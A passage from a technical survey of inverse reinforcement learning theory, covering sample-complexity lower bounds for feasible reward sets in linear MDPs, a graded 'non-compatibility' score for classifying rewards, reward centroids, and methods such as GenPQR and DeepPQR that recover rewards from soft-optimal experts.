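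| 0.3 and 0 | 1 and 0.6 | +0.3, +0.4 | Every θ ≥ 0 |

The expert behaves identically in all three rows, so the feature map alone determines whether its behaviour carries any information about the reward.

In the car example, the differences are (1, −1) in the lane, where the expert holds steady, and (0.5, −0.5) on the verge, where it turns. They point the same way, so any w_h whose first entry is at least as large as its second is feasible. If the expert also held steady on the verge, the second difference would be (−0.5, 0.5). The two entries of w_h would then have to be equal, so every action in every state would have the same value and only constant rewards would remain. Constant rewards are always feasible when a step leads to a next state, because the next-state probabilities add up to 1, which makes a constant linear in the features. They are no more informative than the zero reward.

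Each state the expert visits adds inequalities that w_h must satisfy, but w_h still has only d entries. If a human driver doesn't exactly maximise any linear reward, the feasible set is therefore likely to contain only uninformative rewards once there are enough states. Lazzati and colleagues call the set unstable because changing one of the expert's actions can reduce it from a continuum of rewards to a single one, or expand it from one to a continuum.

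### Weaker and different structure

A lower bound for a class of problems also holds for any larger class. Lazzati and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to several classes that contain linear MDPs and still allow efficient reinforcement learning:

- Problems with low Bellman rank. The rank is that of a matrix of average errors in the Bellman equation, with a row for each policy that might collect the data and a column for each candidate value function.
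- Problems with low eluder dimension, which limits how long a sequence of inputs can be if the value at each one is not already determined by the values at the earlier ones.
- Problems with low Bellman eluder dimension, which generalises both measures.

In linear mixture MDPs, the transition probabilities are an unknown weighted mixture of known models, and the reward can be any function. Lazzati and colleagues sketch a separate proof that learning the feasible set in these MDPs also takes at least S expert queries, because a learner that doesn't know which action the expert takes in a state doesn't know which action should have the higher reward there.

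Averaging errors over equally likely states does not make the set efficiently learnable, because an expert may choose arbitrarily in every state. Averaging does reduce the effect of missing a single state, which moves the set by only 1/S because the states share no reward parameter in this case. But two experts that agree on half the states and differ on all the others have feasible sets half a unit apart even under the averaged distance. A learner that has queried only the states where they agree is therefore off by at least a quarter for one of them.

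### Smoothness assumptions

Perhaps nearby states could stand in for each other. Lazzati and colleagues first suppose that the features are smooth, so that for every action a,

‖φ(s, a) − φ(s′, a)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Nearby states then have similar action values. The theorem holds unchanged, because the features in its hard instances don't depend on the state, so they are already as smooth as possible, and the expert can still deviate in one state.

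They then place the condition on the expert's own choices:

‖φ(s, π^E_h(s)) − φ(s′, π^E_h(s′))‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

This lets the learner identify the expert's action, or at least its features, in states where it hasn't queried the expert. Let Δ be slightly smaller than the smallest nonzero distance between the features of two actions in the same state. The learner covers the state space with balls of radius Δ/(2L) and queries the expert at the centre of each. In any other state, the feature of the expert's action is within Δ/2 of the feature of its action at the nearest centre. Two actions in the same state with different features can't both be that close.

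The number of queries at each step is the covering number, the number of balls required. If a state consists of k coordinates between 0 and 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the covering number is about (L/Δ)^k. For the helicopter's twelve coordinates and L/Δ = 10, it is 10^12, the same as the number of states in the crude grid.

The assumption also excludes ordinary behaviour. Suppose the states form a continuum, the features vary continuously, and different actions always have clearly different features. Wherever a driver switches from holding steady to turning, the features of the driver's actions jump between two almost identical states, so only a driver who never switches satisfies the assumption. Lazzati and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the result because the learner ends up recovering the expert's complete policy instead of generalising from part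 of it.

### A known expert policy

If the learner is simply given the expert's policy, the dependence on S disappears. Lazzati and colleagues prove that

Õ(H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²)

episodes with forward access are then enough in a linear MDP. The learner must also know which states the expert reaches at each step, and ε refers to the milder, averaged distance.

The algorithm begins with reward-free exploration, which collects enough data to plan for any reward. It then estimates the measures μ_h by regularised least squares and combines them with the features to get estimated transition probabilities p̂. It outputs the set of linear rewards under which the expert's actions have the highest optimal values in the estimated environment.

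As in the tabular proof, each reward r in the true feasible set has a partner r̂ in the estimated one, with the same optimal action values. The distance between r and r̂ is the error in estimating the average of V⋆ over the next states. In the tabular case, V⋆ can be almost any function of the state, which introduces a factor of S. Here V⋆ always has the form max_a ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, so the learner needs accurate averages only for a family of functions with d parameters, and the factor S becomes d.

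The bound in the theorem omits a term that appears in the proof, H⁶d^(9/2) log⁴(1/δ)/ε. This term grows more slowly than the others as ε shrinks, but it is the largest at realistic accuracies. With 50 features, 20 steps and ε = 0.5, it is about 180,000 times as large as H⁵d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. A different exploration routine avoids this term and needs on the order of H⁶d³ log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which is fewer at ε = 0.5.

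Nobody can run this algorithm, because it outputs an infinite set of rewards. Even describing the set by its constraints would be difficult. For example, an existing autopilot might count as a known policy, because an engineer can freely run it on any input, but listing all the constraints would still require evaluating it in every state it can reach. The result is useful because it shows that, in linear MDPs, the number of states affects the difficulty of learning only through the expert's policy.

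### Is the target too strict?

The theorem describes the worst case, and its hard instances look contrived. Each deviating expert is optimal only for the zero reward, under which all actions tie. But the theorem doesn't depend on ties. Place the S states evenly around a circle, with state s_k at angle t_k, and use three features:

φ(s_k, a₁) = (cos t_k, sin t_k, 1)/√2 and φ(s_k, a₂) = (0, 0, 0).

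With θ = (0, 0, √2), the reward for action a₁ is 1 in every state, so an expert that always plays a₁ strictly prefers it. With θ proportional to (−cos t_i, −sin t_i, b), the reward for a₁ in state s_k is proportional to b − cos(t_k − t_i). If b is just below 1, this is negative in s_i and positive in every other state, so an expert that plays a₁ everywhere except in s_i also strictly prefers its action in every state. Any reward feasible for this second expert is at most 0 for a₁ in s_i, so it differs by at least 1 from the first reward, which is 1 for a₁ in every state. The counting argument applies as before, with three features instead of one.

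A more serious objection is that the feasible set excludes a reward whether the expert falls slightly or far short of the best return under it. In the single-feature example, if the expert deviates in one of a million equally likely states, its average return under θ = 1 is 0.999999, one millionth short of the best. Under θ = −1, its return is almost the worst possible. The feasible set excludes both rewards. A learner that missed the deviation and returned the whole interval would have added only rewards under which the expert is almost perfect, an error few users would care about. Lazzati and colleagues instead propose a graded measure of how far the expert falls short under each reward.

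In large state spaces, even a small tolerance in the definition of the set makes the sets for the two experts nearly equal. Lazzati and colleagues extend the impossibility theorem to experts whose average return falls short of the optimum by between L and U, where both bounds are known and U is below 1. Their calculation uses the same instances, with equally likely starting states. For L = 0, the expert that always plays a₁ is consistent with every θ from −U to 1. Once SU ≥ 1, the expert that deviates in one state is consistent with every θ from −SU/(S − 1) to 1, or from −1 if that is higher. The two sets differ by at most U/(S − 1), which is about 0.0001 for U = 0.1 and a thousand states, so the learner has to tell these experts apart only if ε is of order U/S.

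The same is true when L > 0 and S > 1/L. In that case, the published formula keeps θ = 1 in the deviating expert's set, but under this reward the expert falls short by only 1/S, which is less than L.

A tolerance stabilises the set because the expert's shortfall scales with the reward, so multiplying a reward by 0.9 also multiplies the shortfall by 0.9. Suppose L = 0 and the learner can estimate the shortfall to within εU for every linear reward. If a reward passes the test by mistake, shrinking it by a fraction of at most ε brings its shortfall below U, so the reward was within ε of the correct set. The same argument covers rewards that fail by mistake. The argument fails when U = 0, because a positive shortfall stays positive however much the reward shrinks. The extended theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning the tolerant set to a fixed accuracy with an amount of data that doesn't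 depend on S.

Returning one reward instead of the whole set doesn't by itself remove the dependence on S. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) averages all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. For a deterministic optimal expert, the rescaled average is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for the other actions there. In states missing from the data, the paper's estimator assigns 1/A to every action.

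Recovering this average exactly still requires demonstrations that together cover every state the expert reaches, as with IRLO and PIRLO, and each demonstration must be at least S steps long. If there are a hundred states and a demonstration visits each with probability at least 0.01, about 760 demonstrations are enough for δ = 0.05. In a continuous state space, the demonstrations would miss almost every state, and the estimated reward would be the same constant in all the states they missed.

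### Several imperfect demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses tolerances to learn from several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal. Each demonstrator has a declared upper limit on how far its return falls short of the optimum. The method keeps the set of rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but not enlarge it. An auxiliary value function makes each limit a linear inequality, so a linear program can search the set.

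Their theorems cover finite state spaces and assume that the learner knows exactly how often each demonstrator visits each state-action pair. They also require that the declared limits exclude none of the target rewards. The error is the largest loss that the truly optimal behaviour incurs under any remaining reward. One theorem bounds this error by the distance between the optimal visit frequencies and the closest mixture of the demonstrators' frequencies, plus the corresponding mixture of the limits. The distance is the sum of absolute differences over all state-action pairs. In a large space, two drivers can follow almost the same path without sharing a single state. The distance between their visit frequencies is then 2, the maximum, and the bound is uninformative.

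Another theorem applies even when no demonstrator is nearly optimal. It requires that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's suboptimality is already close to its limit under a correct reward, and that switching to the wrong reward raises the optimal return by more than it raises that demonstrator's return. The demonstrator's suboptimality then exceeds its limit, which rules out the wrong reward. These conditions can hold when the demonstrators are skilled at different things.

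The limits also depend on the scale of the rewards. Kim and colleagues require the entries of a reward to be non-negative and to sum to 1. If a reward is spread evenly over m state-action pairs, each entry is 1/m. Visit frequencies also sum to 1, so no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 1/m, and a declared limit above 1/m cannot rule out any such reward. As the state space grows, users must tighten the limits or rescale the rewards.

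Kim and colleagues tested the linear program in a grid world with 400 states and 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew only one portal. Under the learned reward, the optimal behaviour fell short by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy baseline, which finds the reward that makes the pooled demonstrations most likely, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. This supports the idea that many partial experts can replace a complete one, but the test used a small state space.

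For large problems, Kim and colleagues replace the tables with two neural networks, one for the reward and one for the value function. Training increases the gap in return between the demonstrators and a poor baseline policy, and adds penalties when a demonstrator exceeds its limit or the value function violates the Bellman inequalities. The second penalty applies only to state-action pairs in the data, so a reward may still make some action outside the data look better than anything the demonstrators did. The networks return one reward rather than the feasible set. Kim and colleagues don't prove that training converges or give a sample bound for this version. They suggest tuning the limits if the true values are unknown. The order-S theorem doesn't rule out success here, because the limits are positive, but no theorem guarantees it.

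The experiment with networks used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and the other four incorrectly. After training on all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% after training on one. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would achieve. Kim and colleagues measured only how the model ranked given answers and did not train a policy on the learned reward.

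## Grading rewards by how well they fit the expert

Lazzati and colleagues call their graded measure of fit non-compatibility. For a reward r and the expert's policy π^E, it is

C(r) = J⋆(r) − J^{π^E}(r),

the best return that any policy reaches under r minus the expert's return under r. A lower score means a better fit, and the feasible set contains exactly the rewards that score 0. With rewards between −1 and 1, the highest possible score is 2H.

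Unlike membership in the set, the score C(r) changes gradually with the reward r. If no entry of r changes by more than η, neither return changes by more than Hη, so C(r) changes by at most 2Hη.

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the definition with a one-state, one-step problem. The expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. The first three rewards in the table are theirs.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility | Best choice |
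|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Cake |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| r₃ | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup |
| r₂/100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | Cake |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

Neither r₁ nor r₂ is feasible, because the cake is worth more than the muffin under both. But the expert, who always eats the muffin, loses only 0.01 by doing so under r₁, compared with 1 under r₂. So r₁ is nearly right as a model of the expert, while r₂ is badly wrong.

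### One deviating state

The proof that learning the feasible set takes on the order of S expert queries compares an expert that always plays a₁ with experts that each play a₂ in just one state. Each reward function in the proof is defined by a number θ between −1 and 1. Action a₁ earns θ in every state, and a₂ earns 0. If all S starting states are equally likely, the scores are as follows.

| Reward | Expert always plays a₁ | Expert deviates in one state | Difference |
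|---|---|---|---|
| θ > 0 | 0 | θ/S | θ/S |
| θ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ < 0 | −θ | −θ(S − 1)/S | −θ/S |

One deviation therefore changes the non-compatibility by at most 1/S. A learner that misses the deviating state gets the feasible set wrong, but still estimates every score to within 1/S.

The learner can score every reward without knowing where the expert deviates. Let f be the probability that the expert plays a₂ in a random starting state. The score is θf for positive θ and −θ(1 − f) for negative θ, so the learner only needs to estimate f, which it can do by counting. By Hoeffding's inequality, log(2/δ)/(2ε²) demonstrations are enough to estimate all the scores to within ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738 demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Learning the feasible set with the same δ takes about 947,000 queries when there are a million states.

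Something similar is true in longer episodes. Suppose the expert reaches a particular state at step h with probability q, and its action there changes. The best return J⋆ doesn't depend on the expert, and the expert's return can change only in episodes that reach this state, from step h onwards. The score therefore changes by at most 2q(H − h + 1). Demonstrations are likely to miss only states with small q, and these have little effect on the score.

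### Accepting or rejecting a reward

An algorithm can accept or reject a single reward even when the full set of rewards is infinite and cannot be listed. Lazzati and colleagues define a classification problem by an environment, an expert's policy, a set ℛ of candidate rewards and a threshold Δ ≥ 0. The task is to accept a candidate r if C(r) ≤ Δ and reject it otherwise. A user with prior knowledge can leave implausible rewards out of ℛ.

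Let ℛ_Δ be the set of candidates with C(r) ≤ Δ. If every reward is a candidate, ℛ₀ is the feasible set, and the sets grow with Δ until ℛ_{2H} contains every reward.

The learner has a fixed set of demonstrations and explores the environment before it receives the reward to classify. Since any candidate might come up, its estimate Ĉ has to be accurate for all of them at once. An algorithm satisfies the PAC requirement if

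P( sup_{r ∈ ℛ} |C(r) − Ĉ(r)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where "sup" stands for the largest error over all candidates. The requirement is about the scores and not the answers, because no finite amount of data can guarantee the right answer for rewards whose scores are arbitrarily close to Δ.

By comparing the estimate with a threshold η other than Δ, the user can choose which kind of mistake to avoid. Let ℛ̂_η be the set of candidates with Ĉ(r) ≤ η. With probability at least 1 − δ,

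ℛ_{Δ−2ε} ⊆ ℛ̂_{Δ−ε} ⊆ ℛ_Δ ⊆ ℛ̂_{Δ+ε} ⊆ ℛ_{Δ+2ε}.

The threshold Δ − ε therefore rules out false acceptances, and Δ + ε rules out false rejections. For Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the options are:

| Threshold η for the estimate | Accepts every reward with | Rejects every reward with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | C(r) ≤ 0.3 | C(r) > 0.5 |
| 0.5 | C(r) ≤ 0.4 | C(r) > 0.6 |
| 0.6 | C(r) ≤ 0.5 | C(r) > 0.7 |

With Δ = 0 and η = ε, the learner accepts every feasible reward and none that scores above 2ε. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because ℛ_{2ε} can be much larger than the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues describe this enlargement as the tradeoff for learning efficiently.

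### An expert known to fall short

If the expert makes mistakes, the true reward has a positive non-compatibility, and a low threshold may reject it. Suppose the user knows that the expert's return falls short of the best by at least L and at most U. Lazzati and colleagues then score a reward by the distance between the shortfall g(r) = J⋆(r) − J^{π^E}(r) and this range:

- L − g(r) if g(r) < L
- 0 if L ≤ g(r) ≤ U
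- g(r) − U if g(r) > U

Setting L = U = 0 gives the original definition. An error of ε in the estimated shortfall changes the distance by at most ε, so the PAC requirement and the nested sets work as before.

In the food example with L = 0.005 and U = 0.02, r₁ scores 0 because its shortfall of 0.01 is within the range, and r₂ scores 0.98. A reward that makes the muffin the best choice scores 0.005 because it fits too well for an expert known to make mistakes.

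Accepting rewards that score at most Δ is the same as accepting shortfalls from L − Δ to U + Δ, so a user who is unsure of L and U can raise Δ, as Lazzati and colleagues suggest. They also extend the definition to soft-optimal experts, who maximise return plus an entropy bonus, by adding the bonus to both returns in C(r).

### What a low score leaves open

Two rewards with the same score can lead to very different behaviour. In Lazzati and colleagues' 2024 version of the food example, the expert's true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate reward of 0.99, 1 and −1 for the same foods scores 0.01. An agent trained on it eats the cake and loses 0.01 under the true reward. Another candidate, with values of 0.99, −1 and 1, also scores 0.01, but an agent trained on it eats the soup and loses 2, the largest possible loss in one step.

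Lazzati and colleagues reply that the scores should be equal. The expert only ate the muffin, so neither the demonstrations nor the feasible set contains any information about whether cake is better than soup.

They also prove that even an algorithm that knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly cannot always find a single reward under which every policy earns nearly what it earns under the true reward. For demonstrations from several environments, they propose looking for a reward whose highest non-compatibility across those environments is small.

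A low score is therefore not enough to make a reward safe to train an agent on. Even a score of 0 isn't, because other policies may do as well as the expert's under the learned reward. Having the expert's policy as the only optimal one doesn't help much, since training usually stops at a nearly optimal policy, which may behave quite differently. According to Lazzati and colleagues, the reward is safe if every nearly optimal policy under it visits state-action pairs about as often as the expert does. The true return of such a policy differs from the expert's by at most the sum of the absolute differences in visit probabilities.

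A high score is more conclusive than a low one. If the expert is optimal, its true reward scores 0, so a reward with a clearly positive score can't be the true one.

Another objection is that the zero reward passes at every threshold. Any other reward also passes a given positive threshold if it is scaled down enough, because C(αr) = αC(r) for every α > 0. For example, r₂ and r₂/100 rank the three foods identically, but r₂ scores 1 and r₂/100 scores 0.01, the same as r₁.

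Lazzati and colleagues answer a reviewer's version of this objection, in which one reward is twice another. They argue that scores are comparable only between rewards on the same scale, so users should adjust for scale first. Rescaling doesn't help with the zero reward, which stays zero at any scale. A user can exclude the zero reward from ℛ. If the expert is known to fall short of optimal by at least L > 0, the zero reward scores L and fails at any threshold below L.

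Lazzati and colleagues also consider the ratio J^{π^E}(r)/J⋆(r) for non-negative rewards, which doesn't change when the reward is rescaled. It is 0.99 for r₁ and 0 for both r₂ and r₂/100, and they set it to 0, the worst value, for the zero reward. But adding a constant to the reward changes the ratio. Adding 0.99 to every entry of r₂/100 raises it from 0 to 0.99, although the ranking of the foods stays the same. They show that no measure based only on the two returns can stay the same under both rescaling and adding a constant while still expressing the size of the shortfall.

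Dividing C(r) by the difference between the best and worst possible returns solves this. The ratio is 0.01 for r₁ and 1 for r₂, however one rescales or shifts the rewards. It is undefined for rewards under which all policies have the same return, including the zero reward, so these are excluded. The worst return under r equals −J⋆(−r), so a learner that can estimate the best return for every reward can also estimate the worst. The estimated ratio is unreliable when the best and worst returns are close.

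A classifier is also limited to checking rewards that someone supplies. But Lazzati and colleagues point out that users often already have a reward, designed or computed, and want to know whether it matches the expert's preferences. They add that finding a particular reward wouldn't be easy with an algorithm that outputs the feasible set either.

One way to find a reward is to minimize C(r). J⋆(r) is the maximum of many linear functions of r, so C(r) is convex, and a search by small improvements can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. But the zero reward is one of the minima, so the search needs an extra condition to exclude it.

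### Averaging the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli average the feasible rewards into a single reward to transfer the expert's behaviour to a new environment, where the transitions may differ and a budget may limit some costs. Feasible rewards are all consistent with the expert's behaviour, but they can require different policies in the new environment. Picking one arbitrarily is risky, and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They therefore look for the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible rewards. Because returns are linear in the reward, this policy is optimal for the average reward, called the centroid.

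Rewards in the feasible set have no upper limit, so the average exists only over a bounded part of the set. Restricting all entries to between −1 and 1 makes some policies optimal for more rewards than others. In the two-step car example, if each entry is drawn uniformly from that range, there is about a 27% chance that the best policy at step 1 is to hold steady in the lane and turn on the verge, and about a 23% chance that it is to hold steady in both states. In each state, the first policy chooses the action more likely to lead to the lane, so both of its actions become more attractive whenever the lane is worth more at step 2.

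Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values V and the losses A that appear in the explicit form of a feasible reward. They choose the limits so that each deterministic policy is optimal for the same volume of rewards, although these volumes may differ in the new environment.

These limits also explain why, in a visited state, the rescaled centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. V is positive as often as negative, so the shaping terms average to zero, and the losses of all the actions the expert avoids have the same average. In an unvisited state, every action is equally likely to be the best, so each gets the average, 1/A.

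The averaging removes all information about why the expert chose its actions. If the expert visits every state, the centroid is the same, up to scale and a constant, as the maximum-margin reward in the car example, and it has the same drawback when the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a grid of 100 cells and reversed the movement actions in the new environment. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells it had visited, even though these actions now moved the agent the opposite way.

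In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the exact centroid is also optimal for the true reward if the assumptions about the expert are correct. In a new environment, such a policy has the smallest average loss, but its loss under the true reward can be much larger than the average.

The number of demonstrations needed is inversely proportional to the probability of visiting the state the expert visits least. Experts who randomise require far more than the 760 demonstrations in the earlier example with a deterministic expert, because the learner has to estimate probabilities instead of just recording which actions occur. For a soft-optimal expert that can reach every state, the centroid is log π^E(a | s), and

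16 log²(4SA/δ) / (p_min π_min ε²)

demonstrations of at least S steps are enough to estimate every entry to within ε. Here p_min is the probability that a demonstration visits the least visited state, and π_min is a known lower bound on the probability of any action. With a hundred states, four actions, p_min = 0.01, π_min = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 14 million demonstrations.

In a continuous state space, p_min is typically zero, so the guarantee does not apply. If the transitions are so random that no policy returns to the recorded states, nearly all policies earn about the same under the centroid estimated for a deterministic expert. The centroid then has a low non-compatibility for much the same reason as the zero reward.

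## Recovering a reward from an estimated policy when the expert acts with some randomness

An expert that always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. If the expert sometimes takes worse actions, but takes better ones more often, the frequencies also indicate how much better they are. A driver who takes the left road four times out of five probably prefers it less strongly than one who takes it 999 times out of 1,000. Several methods therefore estimate the expert's policy first and then calculate a reward from the estimated probabilities.

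### Soft-optimal experts

A soft-optimal expert maximises its discounted return plus an entropy bonus. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ > 0 is the temperature. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write the optimal behaviour as a set of soft Bellman equations:

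Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π^E(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The second equation replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation. The third is the softmax rule, which gives every action a positive probability. As λ approaches 0, the expert becomes an ordinary optimal one.

Economists use the same equations in dynamic discrete choice models, but they interpret the randomness differently. In the model described in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025), each action's reward includes a random shock that the decision-maker sees and the analyst doesn't, and the decision-maker doesn't randomise. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choices the analyst observes follow exactly the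 softmax probabilities, and λ is the scale of the shocks. In a classic application from the 1980s, economists used this approach to explain when a manager replaced bus engines.

Only the ratio r/λ can be learned from the expert's choices, because doubling both the reward r and the temperature λ leaves the policy unchanged. The methods below therefore either assume that λ is known or set it to 1 and measure rewards in units of λ. They also assume that the discount factor γ is known.

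### The log of the policy is itself a reward

Solving the soft Bellman equations for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π^E(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that every function V produces a reward that explains the policy, and that no other rewards explain it. To check the first claim, let Q = λ log π^E + V. The probabilities sum to 1, so λ log Σ_a exp(Q/λ) = V and the soft Bellman equations hold. The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes λ log π^E a valid reward. With λ = 1, this is the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli derive for soft-optimal experts.

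The V terms are shaping, and they are the only part of the reward that the policy leaves free. For an optimal expert, the reward in the explicit form of the feasible set also contained a free loss A(s, a) for each action the expert avoids, but here the policy fixes that loss at −λ log π^E(a | s). A reward table has SA entries, and the policy fixes A − 1 numbers in each state, which leaves one free number per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, where the reward may also change freely in places the expert never reaches.

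The log-policy can be enough for comparing policies. Shaping by V adds V(s) to the value of every policy that starts in s, so it cancels when we compare two policies from the same state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses this to show that log π^E gives the same differences in value between policies as the true reward does, provided the transitions and discount factor stay the same. A hospital that wants to compare two treatment policies by its doctors' own standards could therefore estimate how the doctors choose, without going on to recover their reward. van der Laan and colleagues derive confidence intervals for such estimates.

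This no longer works when the environment changes, because the shaping term contains the old transition probabilities. The user then needs the right V as well.

### Choosing one reward

A normalisation is an extra condition that leaves only one reward. The GenPQR paper, named here after its method (Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward), uses conditions of the form

Σ_a ν(a | s) r(s, a) = b(s) for every state s,

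where the user chooses the reference policy ν and the baseline b. If ν always picks one particular action, the condition fixes that action's reward. This is called an anchor action, and it is typically "do nothing" with a reward of 0. If ν is uniform and b is 0, the rewards in each state average to zero.

Suppose there is one state, λ = 1, and the expert takes the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

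| Condition | Reward of first action | Reward of second action |
|---|---|---|
| V = 0 (log-policy) | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Second action earns 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Rewards average to 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The difference is log 4, or about 1.39, in every row. With a single state, both actions have the same future, so the log-odds measure the difference in immediate reward. With more states, they also include the difference in future value, and the normalisation determines how much of the total is immediate reward and how much is future value.

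A wrong normalisation can produce a reward that leads to bad behaviour when the dynamics change. In the car example, suppose the true reward is 1 in the lane and 0 on the verge, whatever the driver does, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. An analyst wrongly assumes that holding steady earns 0 everywhere. The only reward consistent with this assumption and the driver's behaviour gives −1.70 for turning in the lane and 0.85 for turning on the verge. It reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly in this car. But in a car where the effects of the two actions are swapped, an agent that maximises this reward holds steady in the lane and turns on the verge, and so spends 80% of its time on the verge. An agent with the true reward would spend 85% of its time in the lane.

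Data from a second environment can reveal the mistake, whereas more data of the same kind can't. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two soft-optimal experts usually determine the reward up to a constant if the experts share that reward but have different discount factors or transitions. The two environments must differ enough that no non-trivial change to the reward counts as shaping in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for determining the reward up to a constant. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations are close to singular, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

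### GenPQR

GenPQR needs only the expert's recorded transitions (s, a, s′), and the learner doesn't explore the environment. With λ = 1, it has three steps.

1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state. Its probabilities give an estimate of log π^E(a | s).
2. Solve the linear Bellman equation W(s, a) = log π^E(a | s) − b(s) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} ν(a′ | s′) W(s′, a′).
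3. Calculate the reward as r(s, a) = W(s, a) − Σ_{a′} ν(a′ | s) W(s, a′) + b(s).

W is the value of taking a and then following ν forever, when the reward at each step is log π^E − b. The equation is linear because ν is fixed, so the learner does not have to search for an optimal policy.

In the one-state example, let the second action be the anchor with reward 0, and let γ = 0.9. Then W for the second action is (log 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = −16.09. For the first action, it is log 0.8 + 0.9 × (−16.09) = −14.71. Subtracting the anchor's value gives 1.39 for the first action and 0 for the second, as in the table.

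In a large state space, the learner solves the equation by fitted Q-evaluation, a sequence of regressions. It starts with W = 0. In each round, it evaluates the right-hand side at every recorded transition, using the current W for the next state, and regresses the results on the state and action to get the next W. Any regression method works, including neural networks and boosted trees.

### What the error depends on

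The GenPQR paper measures error as a root mean square over the expert's state-action pairs. Let E_π be the error in the estimated log-policy, and let E_W be the error in solving the linear equation for that estimate. Then the error in the reward is at most

√C_ν · (E_W + (1 + γ√C/(1 − γ)) · E_π).

C_ν is the largest ratio ν(a | s)/π^E(a | s). C is the product of C_ν and two more coverage ratios. One compares how often ν visits each state in the long run with how often that state appears in the data. The other compares the states that follow those in the data with the states ν visits in the long run.

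With fitted Q-evaluation, the bound has four sources of error. A factor of order √(C_ν C)/(1 − γ) multiplies each of them.

| Term, up to constants and logarithms | Source |
|---|---|
| γ^K | Stopping after K rounds |
| ε_F | Regression targets that the chosen class of functions can't represent |
| √(d_W/n) | Sampling noise in the regressions |
| √(d_π/(π_min n)) | Sampling noise in the classifier |

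Here n is the number of transitions, and π_min is the smallest probability that the expert or the classifier gives any action. The dimensions d_W and d_π measure the sizes of the two function classes, roughly by their number of free parameters, and the formula does not include the number of states.

It can still enter through coverage. If ν equals the expert's policy and the data come from its long-run distribution, all the ratios are 1, and the factor on E_π is 10 for γ = 0.9. With the anchor in the one-state example, C_ν = C = 5 and the factor is about 47. The bound is loose in that example because the reward is the difference between two log-probabilities and γ cancels.

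In other problems the ratios are infinite. For a helicopter, "do nothing" is a natural anchor, but always doing nothing causes a crash, so the policy's long-run distribution consists of states that a competent pilot never visits. Setting ν to the expert's policy avoids this, but the user must then know the expert's average reward in each state. In medicine, recorded patient outcomes could provide these averages.

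### DeepPQR and the experiments

GenPQR generalises the method in *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020), which requires an anchor action. Like GenPQR, DeepPQR estimates the policy first, but it then learns the anchor's action value using only the transitions in which the expert took the anchor. The other actions' log-odds relative to the anchor give their values, and a further regression separates the immediate reward from future value.

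The guarantee for DeepPQR assumes that the estimated log-policy is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action. In a large state space, a finite dataset can't ensure this without further assumptions, because it omits most states. The guarantee for GenPQR requires accuracy only on average over the data. It also covers general regression methods, while DeepPQR's covers only a particular type of neural network.

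Geng and colleagues applied DeepPQR to 11 airlines' decisions about whether to enter 1,770 city-pair markets, with "don't enter" as the anchor. The five markets with the highest estimated reward for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. The method also predicted entry decisions better than a model with a linear reward. Implausibly, American appeared more likely to enter markets as the number of competitors rose. Geng and colleagues attribute this to factors missing from the data.

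The GenPQR paper compares the two methods in a simulation based on DeepPQR's, with five-dimensional continuous states, five actions and γ = 0.9. Both methods received the same estimated policy. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Anchor's share of actions | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, DeepPQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
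|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
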